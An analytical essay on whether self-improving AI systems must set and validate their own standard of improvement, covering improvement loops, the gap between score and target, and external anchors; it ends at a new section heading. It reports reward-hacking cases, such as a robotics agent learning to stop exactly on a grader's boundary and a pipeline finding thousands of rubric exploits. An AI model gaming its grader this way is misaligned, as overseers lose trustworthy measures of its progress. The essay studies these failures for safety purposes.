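# Must a Self-Improving System Set and Check Its Own Standard of Improvement?

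## What it means to set, apply and check a standard

A self-improving system takes part in producing a better version of itself. The idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a capable enough machine could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets his proposal as a feedback process in technology, in which the improving system can be made up of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers, and need not be a single program that rewrites its own code. Researchers now build modest versions of this, mostly around large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it), and usually call the process recursive self-improvement.

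A self-improving system needs a way to tell better from worse, since a system that kept every change it made would change without reliably improving. Some people hold that improvement can sustain itself only if the system sets its own measure of "better" and checks whether that measure is right. Judging this claim requires care with words, because "self-graded" and "self-sustaining" can each describe several different arrangements.

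### The parts of an improvement loop

Nearly all of these systems run on the cycle described in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). The system proposes a change, evaluates it, and keeps it if it succeeds, and the modified system then enters the next round. A simple example is autoresearch, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to the web page *karpathy/autoresearch*, an AI coding agent gets a small but real setup for training a language model. The agent edits the code, trains for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the edit, and repeats the process. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that about 700 such experiments yielded about 20 changes that transferred, and that the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

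The *target* is what ought to improve, such as the truth of answers, the strength of play or the quality of a language model. The *standard* is the rule by which one version counts as better than another. In autoresearch, it is validation loss, the model's error in predicting text outside its training data. The *grader* applies the standard to a case and returns a score. It might be a person, a test suite, a proof checker or another model. The *improver* proposes the changes, and in autoresearch it is the coding agent.

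A standard may not track its target. Some methods, for example, ask a model the same question many times and reward the most common answer. These methods aim for correct answers but use agreement as the standard. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that agreement is only a proxy for correctness, and a fragile one when the model repeats the same mistake across its samples.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give the gap a simple notation. The score of a candidate version $c$ is

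$$r(c) = u(c) + e(c),$$

where $u$ is the candidate's value on the target and $e$ is the error, meaning everything else that went into the score. Now take a loop that replaces the current version $s$ whenever a candidate outscores it. The loop acts on the difference

$$r(c) - r(s) = [u(c) - u(s)] + [e(c) - e(s)],$$

and only the first bracket is improvement. Suppose a change costs two points on the target but appeals to some quirk of the grader worth five. The score rises by three and the loop keeps the change. Nothing in the number three reveals how it split. More scoring helps with part of the problem: Chen, Zhu and Zheng divide $e$ into random noise, which averages out over repeated measurements, and systematic bias, such as a grader's preference for long or plausible answers, which does not. The notation also assumes that score and value share a scale, or that some calibration can give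 them one. That is a fair assumption for the share of problems solved. For good prose it is much less obvious.

Evidence about the split has to come from an *audit*, a measurement of improvement that played no part in choosing which changes to keep. Chen, Zhu and Zheng say that an independent audit must use tasks the loop never used for selection and a grader that doesn't share the systematic errors of the loop's own grader. If the loop's own grader marks new questions, the audit may still repeat those errors.

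They also recount a robotics project by Jiaming Wang in which demanding tests were not enough. The loop accepted a new skill only after it passed replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. Over 123 rounds, the agent never succeeded at the target task. The grader for reaching movements used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on it.

### Who makes it, who applies it, who checks it

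A pupil who marks her own arithmetic from the key at the back of the book is grading herself. But she did not write the key and cannot change it, and if it contains a misprint she may never find out. The term "self-graded" conflates three questions: who set the standard, who applies it, and who checks that it measures what it is meant to measure.

An *outside standard* is one that the improving system did not make and cannot change, and a *self-supplied standard* is one that it made or can change. *Self-grading* concerns only who applies the standard, so it can occur with either kind. *Validating* a standard means finding out, through a check that could have failed, whether a higher score means being closer to the target. An *anchor* is evidence that is fixed outside the loop and used for such a check.

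| Case | Who made the standard? | Who applies it? | Who checks that it tracks the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student whose teacher marks the work | The teacher or an exam board | The teacher | Later courses and employers, who see what the student can do |
| A chess program that plays itself under fixed rules | The people who settled the rules of chess | The program, by running the rules | Nobody needs to, if the target is winning |
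| A writer who judges drafts by a taste that came from others | Teachers and other writers, though the writer can now revise it | The writer | Editors and readers, if they get to see the work |
| A system that rewrites its own definition of "better" | The system | The system | Nobody, unless an anchor exists |

The chess program is a special case that is easy to overgeneralize from. The rules of chess define a win, so the standard and the target coincide and $e$ is zero for any finished game. If the target were instead to be an instructive opponent for beginners, the two would no longer coincide, even though the program and the rules were the same. Even when the target is winning, the program's own mid-game estimate of who stands better can be wrong, and it is repeatedly corrected against an outside standard.

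All of the writer's taste came from elsewhere, but it counts as self-supplied once the writer can revise it. Language models that judge their own outputs are in roughly the same position, since their standard for a good answer came from human text. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, lists an earlier method of this kind, Self-Rewarding Language Models, which uses the model's own judgements to improve both its answers and its judging.

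That already partly fits the table's last row. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a pipeline that goes further. It generates its own tasks and rubrics (written marking criteria), searches for ways to score well on a rubric without deserving to, and repairs the rubric before training on it. A rubric can fail this check, and the search found 12,147 exploits. But the same system both finds and repairs the exploits, so a fault that neither step can detect would survive. Better evidence that the repaired rubrics track anything comes from a separate medical benchmark, HealthBench Professional, where two sizes of model beat a simpler self-improvement baseline by 10.9 and 12.4 points.

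A system can also set more or less of its own standard. *RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for self-improving agents, has three settings. In the first, the improver receives a named benchmark and feedback from it. In the second, it receives only a broad area of ability and must formulate a concrete problem and build its own evidence of progress. In the third, it also chooses the direction. In all three, the experimenters measure the final gains separately and never use those measurements to accept a change along the way. The improver can therefore set much of the standard it works by while someone else checks the results.

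Whether a system sets, applies or checks its own standard depends on what counts as part of the system. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, separates the rules a system runs on, the mechanism that changes them and the criterion for keeping a change. In ordinary machine learning these are the model's weights, the optimizer and the loss function. A model trained by an outside optimizer does not modify itself, though the model and optimizer together may. Koch adds that widening the boundary changes the object under study but does not make the smaller part more self-directed. If the whole laboratory counts as the system, staff included, its standards are self-made almost by definition, whether or not the software sets any of them.

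### Outside people or outside the loop

Correction "from outside" can come from people or from the world. When a robot drops a cup or a program fails to compile, the failure is a correction that no person issued. A system can therefore run with nobody watching and still be corrected regularly.

*A-RSI* (2026), for example, sets out to train a model on images and text without any human-written answer labels. Having the model vote on its own answers would have trained it on its own errors. Instead, a fixed library of programs, also written by a model, creates each task and computes the reference answer. That answer does not depend on what the learning model believes, but it does depend on each program posing the question it appears to pose. This provides a real guarantee, though a weaker one than a physical measurement would.

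The terms used in the literature tend to obscure this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, calls a loop closed when the system generates, validates and applies its improvements without human review. *CARE* uses the term in much the same way. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) also describes a "closed-loop" lifecycle, but states that "self" leaves room for outside verifiers and teacher models. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats closure as a matter of degree that depends on how far the system itself generates tasks, obtains feedback, and selects and commits updates.

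A stricter sense is more useful for the question of standards. A *closed loop* is one whose tasks, scores and evidence all come from the system itself, with no independent signal of correctness. In this sense the chess program's loop is open, even if the program runs in isolation for a year, because the rules of chess determine the results of its games. A human reviewer does not open a loop by approving each change after reading only the system's own report of its success, because the approval adds no evidence.

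### Two senses of "self-sustaining"

A fire sustains itself when its heat is enough to light more fuel, though it still draws air from outside. Improvement is self-sustaining in this *dynamic* sense when each round's gains are enough to produce the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats something close to this as the defining feature of recursive improvement and distinguishes it from autonomy, the share of the work that AI systems do with little human direction.

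*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) turns the dynamic idea into a slightly harder test. A round shows "positive recursive gain" if the successor can make a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than its producer, or a greater one with the same resources. Several such rounds in a chain count as recursive improvement. One fixed outer system evaluates the whole chain, so this exact version of the dynamic sense has an outside standard built into it.

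It is hard to show that an improver has become better, because the system it works on changes too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng imagine two starting systems with equal scores, where any improver gains 0.1 from one and 0.8 from the other. If an early improver is tested on the first system and a later improver on the second, the later one seems far better, even though both would gain the same amount from a given system. They propose running both improvers from identical starting points on the same budget and auditing what they produce. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four had done this. In one of them, MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. In another, STOP, the self-improved improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. This evidence gives the dynamic sense some support, but not much.

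The *stronger* sense adds independence, meaning that improvement continues without any standard from outside. Yang and colleagues' two requirements, autonomy and continuity, do not guarantee this. Autonomy in their sense rules out ongoing human annotation, and continuity requires each round to build on the last, but a loop that relies on a proof checker written by people could satisfy both. Independence does not guarantee progress either. The claim about self-made standards is that improvement which lasts must in the end also be independent.

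### Fixed evaluators and changing ones

Chen, Wang and Qu rightly put this difference at the centre of their survey. In their definition of self-improvement, "better" always means better according to some evaluator, their word for whatever supplies the score. They separate *bounded self-refinement*, where a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, from *open-ended* recursive self-improvement, where the system also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. They call the bounded kind convergent and evaluable, and the open-ended kind divergent in principle. Scores from rounds five and ten are comparable if the evaluator stays fixed, but if it changes between them, the score can rise for that reason alone.

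Nearly all the papers they collected study the bounded kind. Their search terms shaped the sample, the sorting was largely automatic, one annotator made the corrections, and the sample leaves out work that companies have not published. The imbalance is probably too large for these faults to explain.

Their definition of "open-ended" combines two properties that can occur separately, since a system may change its grader and still be checked against a fixed reference. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, replaces its graders as it runs and tests each replacement against fixed objective or human labels. Among the 90 studies in their count that called their own systems recursively self-improving, 14 let the system change its evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those 14 reported no fixed external reference for the changes. These figures are approximate because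 an AI assistant did the first round of coding and people checked only part of it. Even a perfectly bounded loop can keep refining itself against a standard that no longer measures what it was meant to, and Chen, Wang and Qu also concede that neither axis of their scheme, what improves and who validates it, records whether the criterion in use is still the right one.

People disagree about whether "recursive" should describe systems that improve against a fixed standard or only those that also change the standard. *From Grind to Grasp* holds the evaluator fixed so that rounds stay comparable. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the word for systems that also make their standard stricter, so that later rounds face a harder test that the system still cannot cheat. Some of this disagreement is only about the label, but the post's condition demands much more than a changed standard,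 and the post concludes that no public system has met it. Koch asks only whether a system revises its own criterion at all, and found no uncontroversial example among current artificial systems, because designers or some higher fixed criterion generally govern the change.

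## The argument that lasting improvement needs a self-made standard

Even if current systems don't clearly revise their own criteria, lasting improvement might require it. The argument that it does runs as follows.

1. A change is an improvement only relative to a standard.
2. Any fixed standard sooner or later stops telling better from worse.
3. So continued improvement needs new standards.
4. If others supply the new standards, others sustain the improvement.
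5. So a system that sustains its own improvement must supply its own standards.
6. An unchecked standard can let scores rise while the target recedes.
7. If others do the checking, others again sustain the improvement.
8. So the system must also validate its standards.

Steps 2 and 6 are largely empirical. How long a fixed standard stays useful varies a great deal between, say, a proof checker and a school exam. Scores can also diverge from the targets they are meant to measure. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy on hidden answers did not change. The remaining steps depend mostly on reasoning, and most of the argument's problems are in those steps.

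Richard Sutton, Tom Schaul, and Tennison Liu with Mihaela van der Schaar have each made a strong case for part of the argument, but none defends all of it.

### Why people want systems to check themselves

Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, numbers that score the results of its actions. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) proposed a "Verification Principle" that an AI system can build up and keep knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself." He argued that if a system can't tell whether it is working properly, people have to find and fix its errors, so it can't grow beyond what people can monitor. He had in mind projects like CYC, a huge hand-built database of common-sense facts, which had no way of checking that birds have wings.

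In a note from the day before, Sutton (2001) describes what such a check might involve. A robot with a visual chair detector needs people to tell it which detections were really chairs. If the robot also has routines for sitting down and can measure whether it managed to sit, it can correct the detector on its own. The test is separate from the skill, so a robot may have a good procedure for getting to the lunchroom but no way to recognise that it ended up somewhere else.

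A system can also check its own decisions without checking the standard it uses to judge them. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, checked each move by searching through the positions that could follow, but people had tuned the function that scored those positions. The backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own scoring function, which Sutton considers a major strength.

Sutton returned to the subject in a 2026 talk. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, in which a system produces different options, tests them and keeps the ones that work. A model that only generates text or images has variation but lacks evaluation, without which, he said, a valuable novelty "flickers away and is lost". He exempted from this criticism systems such as AlphaProof, which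 writes formally checkable mathematics, and Claude Code, which writes programs that either run or fail.

Sutton's account doesn't require a self-made standard. He accepts a checkmate, a valid proof or a person picking the best of several images as evaluation. He wants machines to manage all three stages alone over long periods, but he doesn't claim that discovery fails when the evaluation comes from elsewhere.

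*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) makes a stronger case for step 3, that continued improvement needs new standards. Liu and van der Schaar define metacognitive learning as knowing one's own abilities, the demands of a task and the available ways of learning; planning what to learn and how; and evaluating how the learning went. It is intrinsic when the agent does these things and extrinsic when a mechanism designed by people does them. Most current agents rely on extrinsic mechanisms, which Liu and van der Schaar expect to fail when the domain changes or the agent's abilities grow. A procedure that improves reasoning by training on correct answers may be useless to an agent learning fine motor skills. A fixed loop also loses its effect when the agent's ability to produce solutions outpaces its ability to judge them.

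The evidence for this argument is three case studies, two of which bear on standards. In STaR, a method that trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning reaches a known answer, people fixed nearly everything in advance. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chose its own next tasks and did better than it did with a curriculum designed by experts. This supports self-direction in choosing tasks, but Voyager's method of learning stayed fixed. Its measures of progress included the number of distinct skills it had acquired and the items it had crafted.

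Liu and van der Schaar call these observations preliminary. They would divide the work between people and the agent, because an agent with sole charge of its goals might get stuck in unproductive loops or move away from human values. People might, for example, set the aims and limits while the agent runs its own learning within them.

### What a sealed system would need

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers how an agent could improve inside a system with no inputs or outputs. An observer outside the system measures how well the agent performs, but these measurements can't reach the agent. It therefore has to learn from internal proxies, such as a reward function or a critic (a component that scores outputs).

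Schaul derives three conditions for the agent to keep improving:

- *Feedback*. The internal scores must be informative enough to learn from and must agree with the observer's measure throughout.
- *Coverage*. The agent must keep generating varied enough experience wherever the observer's measure applies. Perfect scoring doesn't help if the agent never tries the better option.
- *Scale*. The agent needs enough computing power and memory. Schaul treats a shortage of these as probably temporary.

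The feedback condition is the hardest to meet. Reinforcement learning can use feedback to correct behaviour, but it can't correct the feedback itself. Schaul thinks no current way of training language models gives a sealed system the feedback it needs. Next-word prediction ties a model to real text but is a poor measure of usefulness. Human preferences match what people want by definition, but people outside the system have to keep supplying them. A reward model trained on stored preferences could work inside a sealed system, but the agent can learn to exploit it.

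Schaul's worked example is an agent that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The sealed system contains a proof checker and a collection of theorems and conjectures, and the agent gets one point for every new verified proof of a statement in the collection. It may also formulate lemmas, smaller results that help prove larger ones. Over time it could learn to state more reusable lemmas and prove more of the collection, until the Riemann hypothesis comes within reach. This loop is not closed by the stricter definition, because the proof checker gives an independent signal of correctness. He concedes that choosing mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem.

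Sutton and Schaul ask for different things. Sutton wants the system to be able to find its own mistakes. Schaul's feedback condition requires the internal scores to match a measure the agent never sees, and good design or luck could produce that match without the agent checking anything. A system could also check its own knowledge and still fail Schaul's condition. Sutton's robot might become excellent at finding things to sit on when its owner wanted it to find antiques. Its knowledge would be verified, but it would have made no progress by the owner's measure. The robot also learns from contact with the world, which Schaul rules out for his agent by construction.

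So Schaul's conditions don't imply that the agent must make its own standard. Whoever sets up the system is mostly responsible for meeting them, and outside the thought experiment, Schaul expects designers to keep checking the system and intervening.

One of his remarks does favour a self-made standard. He argues that, complications in the learning process aside, letting an agent modify more of itself can only raise the limit on its performance, because it could always restore the newly editable parts to their old settings. This argument is reasonable for memory or code but much weaker for the standard itself, because an agent that has changed its standard would judge the old one by the new one and might see no reason to go back.

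### Does every improvement need a standard?

Suppose a model learns only to reproduce its predecessor's outputs. Perfect training would recreate the predecessor, while imperfect training would produce a different model, but nothing ensures that it is better. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use this case to argue that runaway improvement needs a criterion that gives it direction and stays meaningful as the system changes. Schaul agrees that without feedback there is only self-modification.

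Step 1 is still slightly too strong. If a copying error happens to make a model more truthful, the model has improved, even if no rule detects the change. A target is enough to make the change an improvement. The system needs a standard only when it has to keep the change because it is better. A safer premise, which is strong enough for the rest of the argument, is that improvements accumulate reliably only if something selects for them.

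It also matters what the standard measures. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, agents modify themselves and produce descendants. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that an agent's own benchmark score correlated only weakly with its descendants' performance, at 0.27 to 0.44. A score pooled over the descendants correlated more strongly, at 0.63 to 0.78. If each round's gains are supposed to produce the next, a system that always keeps the current top scorer may pass over agents that would produce better descendants.

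### New tasks under an old rule

Even if every fixed test eventually stops separating better from worse, the system may need only new tasks, not a new standard. When every pupil scores full marks on an arithmetic paper, the teacher can write harder sums without changing what counts as a right answer. In self-play the opponent gets stronger while the rules of the game stay the same. In Schaul's example the agent keeps adding lemmas and the proof checker never changes.

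The best reply is that this works only where one rule covers an unlimited supply of tasks, as in proof and chess. Useful advice and good research probably have no such rule. Schaul himself doubts that anyone can easily write a single scoring rule for everything expressible in language. He proposes many narrow "language games" instead, each with its own scoring function.

But then something has to choose which games to play. Schaul suggests a "meta-critic" that judges whether a game does more good than harm overall, possibly after the agent has played it for a while. Judging games this way is easier than scoring every sentence correctly, since individual games can be imperfect. But the meta-critic still applies a standard, and that standard has to match what the observer wants. Schaul says that if the agent also invents the games, the whole process no longer has a well-defined source of feedback.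 He leaves open whether substitutes such as the agent's rate of learning would be enough.

Step 3 therefore holds for some targets and fails for others, depending on how far a single rule can stretch.

### Who sustains the improvement?

Step 4 is the claim that if others supply the standards, others sustain the improvement. But "sustain" can have either the dynamic sense or the stronger sense, which also requires independence.

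If step 4 is about independence, it is true by definition, because improvement that relies on other people's standards isn't independent of them. But then step 5 means only that improvement without outside standards must do without outside standards. That is trivially true, and it gives no reason to think that improvement that relies on outside standards must end.

If step 4 uses the dynamic sense, it makes a substantial claim that can be false. Suppose a coding agent works under a large human-written test suite, and each version finds the next improvement with less computation than the last. The gains compound even though the agent wrote none of the tests. The argument is persuasive only if readers take its certainty from the first meaning and its importance from the second, dynamic one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids this confusion by saying that autonomous self-improvement need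 not be fully independent of human infrastructure or resources, as long as one states how much people are involved and where.

A defender of step 4 can answer that good standards take work. *The Reward Problem*, a 2024 workshop paper, asks how the behaviour of AI agents can become more diverse and complex if people must put significant effort into defining rewards for every new goal. If improvement constantly needs new standards and only people can write them, at some point a better improver no longer speeds anything up, because it spends its time waiting for people to write them. Improvement would then fail even in the dynamic sense. Sutton similarly worries about systems that outgrow their human monitors, and Liu and van der Schaar complain that constant human control slows progress.

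This is the best defence of step 4, but it turns a point of logic into a question about rates. Whether writing standards is a bottleneck depends on how often the system needs a new one, how long it takes to write, and how many rounds of improvement it supports. A standard that takes a month to write is hardly a bottleneck if it lasts ten years, but a severe one if it lasts a week. Faster tools for writing standards would also change the answer, even if people still decided which standards to adopt.

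### Standards that nobody supplies

The move from step 4 to step 5 assumes that a standard comes either from other people or from the system. Sutton's robot shows another possibility, because whether it manages to sit in a chair doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, including its own. No engineer has to be present, and the robot can't pass the test by changing its idea of a chair.

Zenil and colleagues distinguish autonomy from "endogenisation", their term for a loop becoming strictly closed. An autonomous system needs little human labour, but it can still read instruments, run experiments and submit its conjectures to independent checks. In a closed loop, a high score may mean only that the system has become more self-consistent. They think it matters that something can still prove the system wrong, but that this doesn't have to be a person.

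This is a strong objection to step 5, but there is a good reply. Physical events produce outcomes but don't determine which ones count as success. Whether the robot fell is a physical fact, but a person decided that it should be able to sit on the chair rather than stand on it. *The Reward Problem* is about this kind of decision. Chen, Wang and Qu make a similar division in automated research, where people still choose the directions. They say this choice is partly a problem of verification and partly the prior problem of deciding what deserves evaluation.

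Evolution, one of Sutton's examples of variation and selection, seems to work without anyone choosing a standard. Organisms that reproduce leave descendants, and no one has to decide that reproduction counts as success. But evolution produces whatever reproduces well. Anyone who wants truer answers or better medicines from such a process has to choose a standard by which those survive.

So a system can get its evidence without humans supplying it and still need someone, or something, to specify the evidence's purpose. That doesn't fully support step 5, since people might specify that purpose once, in general terms, and leave the system to work from it for a long time. Step 5 is plausible mainly when the purpose itself has to keep changing.

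### Checking results and checking the standard

A system can check its work without having made the standard, like the pupil with the answer key. Sutton's principle therefore doesn't support step 5, though it is easy to think it does. TD-Gammon, for example, revised its scoring function, which estimated who was ahead during a game, but not what counts as winning at backgammon.

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook, Sutton and Andrew Barto treat the computation of rewards as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the agent's body. They argue that the agent must not be able to change the reward arbitrarily, because the reward defines the task. They also warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to do that and lose the game. Self-verification in Sutton's sense is therefore compatible with a completely fixed outside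 standard, and the textbook's account of a task requires something close to one.

Defenders of step 8 can reply that this doesn't address their real concern, which is whether the standard itself is right. A program rewarded for capturing pieces may verify every capture correctly and still lose, with no way to find out that captures were the wrong thing to reward. Sutton and Barto leave it to the designers to make sure that the rewards express what the designers want. If the target is hard to define, or the designers got it wrong, somebody has to check the standard, and a system that only checks its results against that standard can't do so.

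According to step 7, if others do this checking, they are again the ones who sustain the improvement. This has the same flaw as step 4, since someone who inspects a factory's safety once a year doesn't run the factory. When the outsiders leave, however, a system without new standards may simply stall, while one without checks may keep improving its scores in the wrong direction, which is worse and harder to notice. Outside checks are therefore important, but this doesn't show that they have to be frequent.

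Zenil and colleagues have a simple model of how much outside correction a loop needs. It concerns training data, but it helps here. Let $P$ be a correct outside distribution and $Q_t$ the model's distribution in round $t$. Each round mixes in a share $\alpha_t$ of the outside distribution:

$$Q_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t + \alpha_t P.$$

The fraction of the original discrepancy that remains after $t$ rounds is the product

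$$\beta_t = \prod_{s<t}(1-\alpha_s).$$

Suppose the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After 99 rounds, the outside share has fallen to 1%, and only 1% of the discrepancy remains. If the shares are instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about 29% of the discrepancy never goes away. As long as no share reaches one, the discrepancy disappears in the long run exactly when the shares add up to infinity. Outside correction can therefore shrink towards zero and still remove the whole discrepancy, provided it doesn't shrink too fast.

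The calculation leaves out sampling noise and assumes that the outside source is right. It applies to checking standards only if each check removes a similar proportion of the remaining error, which may not be true of a grader's hidden bias. Still, it shows that "others do some of the checking" can mean anything from constant supervision to an occasional correction.

A system can also share the work of checking with others. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the system proposes new graders and compares them with the old ones, but it checks them against answers that come from outside. Step 7 treats checking as a single job done either by the system or by others, so it doesn't cover this arrangement.

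### The versions that survive

The strongest version of the claim is that improvement can last only if the system makes its own standards and validates them without outside evidence. The eight steps don't establish this, because they reach it only by changing the meaning of "sustain" in steps 4 and 7. It may also be logically impossible to validate a standard using only that standard. If so, this version implies that no improvement lasts.

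A more defensible version of the argument uses evidence from outside the system. To improve across an open-ended range of goals, the system must propose new standards and test them using experiments, proofs or other anchors it can't alter. This is close to what Liu and van der Schaar want, though they would keep people involved in choosing the goals. The argument depends on whether fixed standards eventually become inadequate for the targets people care about, and on whether a system can revise its standards without gradually learning to satisfy the anchor without improving.

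An even weaker claim is that human-made standards slow improvement down. On this view, people could supply and check standards indefinitely, but the system would eventually improve no faster than they could do this. Whether that is true depends on how quickly standards stop being useful compared with how quickly people can write and test replacements, perhaps with the system's help.

Sutton's own principle is weaker still. A system must be able to check its results, but someone else can set the standard it uses. It is still unclear how far such checks extend beyond games, proofs and working code, where clear results are easy to get.

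The weakest version of the argument is only that improvements accumulate reliably when something selects for them. This is hard to deny, but it leaves open who or what does the selecting, and whether the selection still favours the target after a thousand rounds.

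## How far a standard set from outside can carry improvement

The second step of the argument was that any fixed standard eventually stops distinguishing better from worse. Some standards fail in this way within about a year of their launch, while others have guided improvement for decades and show little sign of failing. How long a standard lasts depends mostly on whether it comes with a fixed list of tasks.

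### Why finite tests run out

Suppose a loop keeps a change only if the new version solves more problems on a test of $N$ pass-or-fail problems. The score has only $N+1$ possible values, so the loop can keep at most $N$ changes. In practice the test loses its usefulness well before that. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the share of benchmark $b$ that model $m$ solves as

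$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores respond to capability. A small gain in capability raises the score in proportion to $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 when a model solves half the problems and about 0.02 when it solves 98% of them. Near the top, then, the same advance moves the score about a thirteenth as far, and random noise can easily hide it.

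FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, was saturated in fourteen months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because people had to repair the standard in the meantime. The original set had 50 problems, while Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is a corrected set of 43, part of a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

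When a benchmark saturates, someone usually writes a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on the old and new tests aren't comparable, so nobody can draw a long trend line through them. Ho and colleagues' model can place both tests on one scale of capability if some AI models take both. A chain of finite tests can then measure progress beyond the range of any one of them, but people still have to write each new test.

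Models can also pass a test without the skill it was meant to measure. In one common test, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It was right about 67% of the time on one widely used dataset and 53% on another, while guessing would be right about a third of the time on either. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as using "not" and "nobody" in contradictions. Unlike a saturated test, a test with such clues still separates models, but partly by how well they pick up the clues.

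### Standards with no last question

A game against an opponent that also improves doesn't have a fixed list of problems. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes such a case. The program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random play and the rules of Go. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search procedure used the network to find better moves than it suggested alone. Training then moved the network's suggestions towards the search's choices and its estimates towards the actual results. A new version of the network began generating the practice games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best version.

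Under the Elo rating system, which converts win rates into points, a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 points. Each new champion had to win by roughly the same margin against a stronger opponent. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, dropped the 55% test and updated one network continuously. For both programs, the rules of the game were the only outside standard.

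Self-play in Go and chess is limited as evidence because both games have perfect play, which puts a ceiling on improvement. In chess, strong programs may already be close enough to that ceiling that results reveal less about which is stronger. When AlphaZero played 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Organisers of computer chess tournaments have kept the rules but changed the tasks, now often starting games from deliberately lopsided openings so that more of them end in a win.

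The more serious problem is that beating the current opponent doesn't guarantee beating every opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. Amateurs could beat the attacking programs. These programs lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it, apparently because KataGo didn't detect the threat. Schaul's feedback condition held, since the rules of Go scored every one of KataGo's training games correctly, but his coverage condition failed because KataGo's practice opponents hadn't used this strategy.

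Mathematics has no ceiling of this kind. In any formal system strong enough for ordinary mathematics, no computable formula can take the length of a theorem and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one existed, a program could decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to the limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement. There are therefore always harder theorems to prove, and the same proof checker can check their proofs.

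*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that practised on about 80 million formal statements, with a proof checker verifying its proofs. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants and trained on those before trying the original again. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. However, people translated the problems into formal language, and a proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means the same as the English one.

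By the time AI systems had saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, Naam could cite OpenAI's report that an AI-generated proof had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof holds up, it is a good example of how a rule for checking proofs can still measure improvement after an exam based on that rule no longer can.

Predicting the world also supplies new questions for as long as things keep happening. Let $P$ be the true distribution of outcomes and $Q$ a forecaster's probabilities. The average penalty under the usual logarithmic score is

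$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\log Q] = H(P) + D(P\,\|\,Q).$$

$H(P)$ is the unpredictability of the events themselves, which no forecaster can remove. $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ measures how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities, and it reaches zero only when they match. Improving by this standard therefore means forecasting more accurately, until the forecasts are perfect. But the remaining gains may become too small to measure with the data available, and better prediction may not be what anyone needs, which was Schaul's complaint about training on text.

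### Searching for better programs

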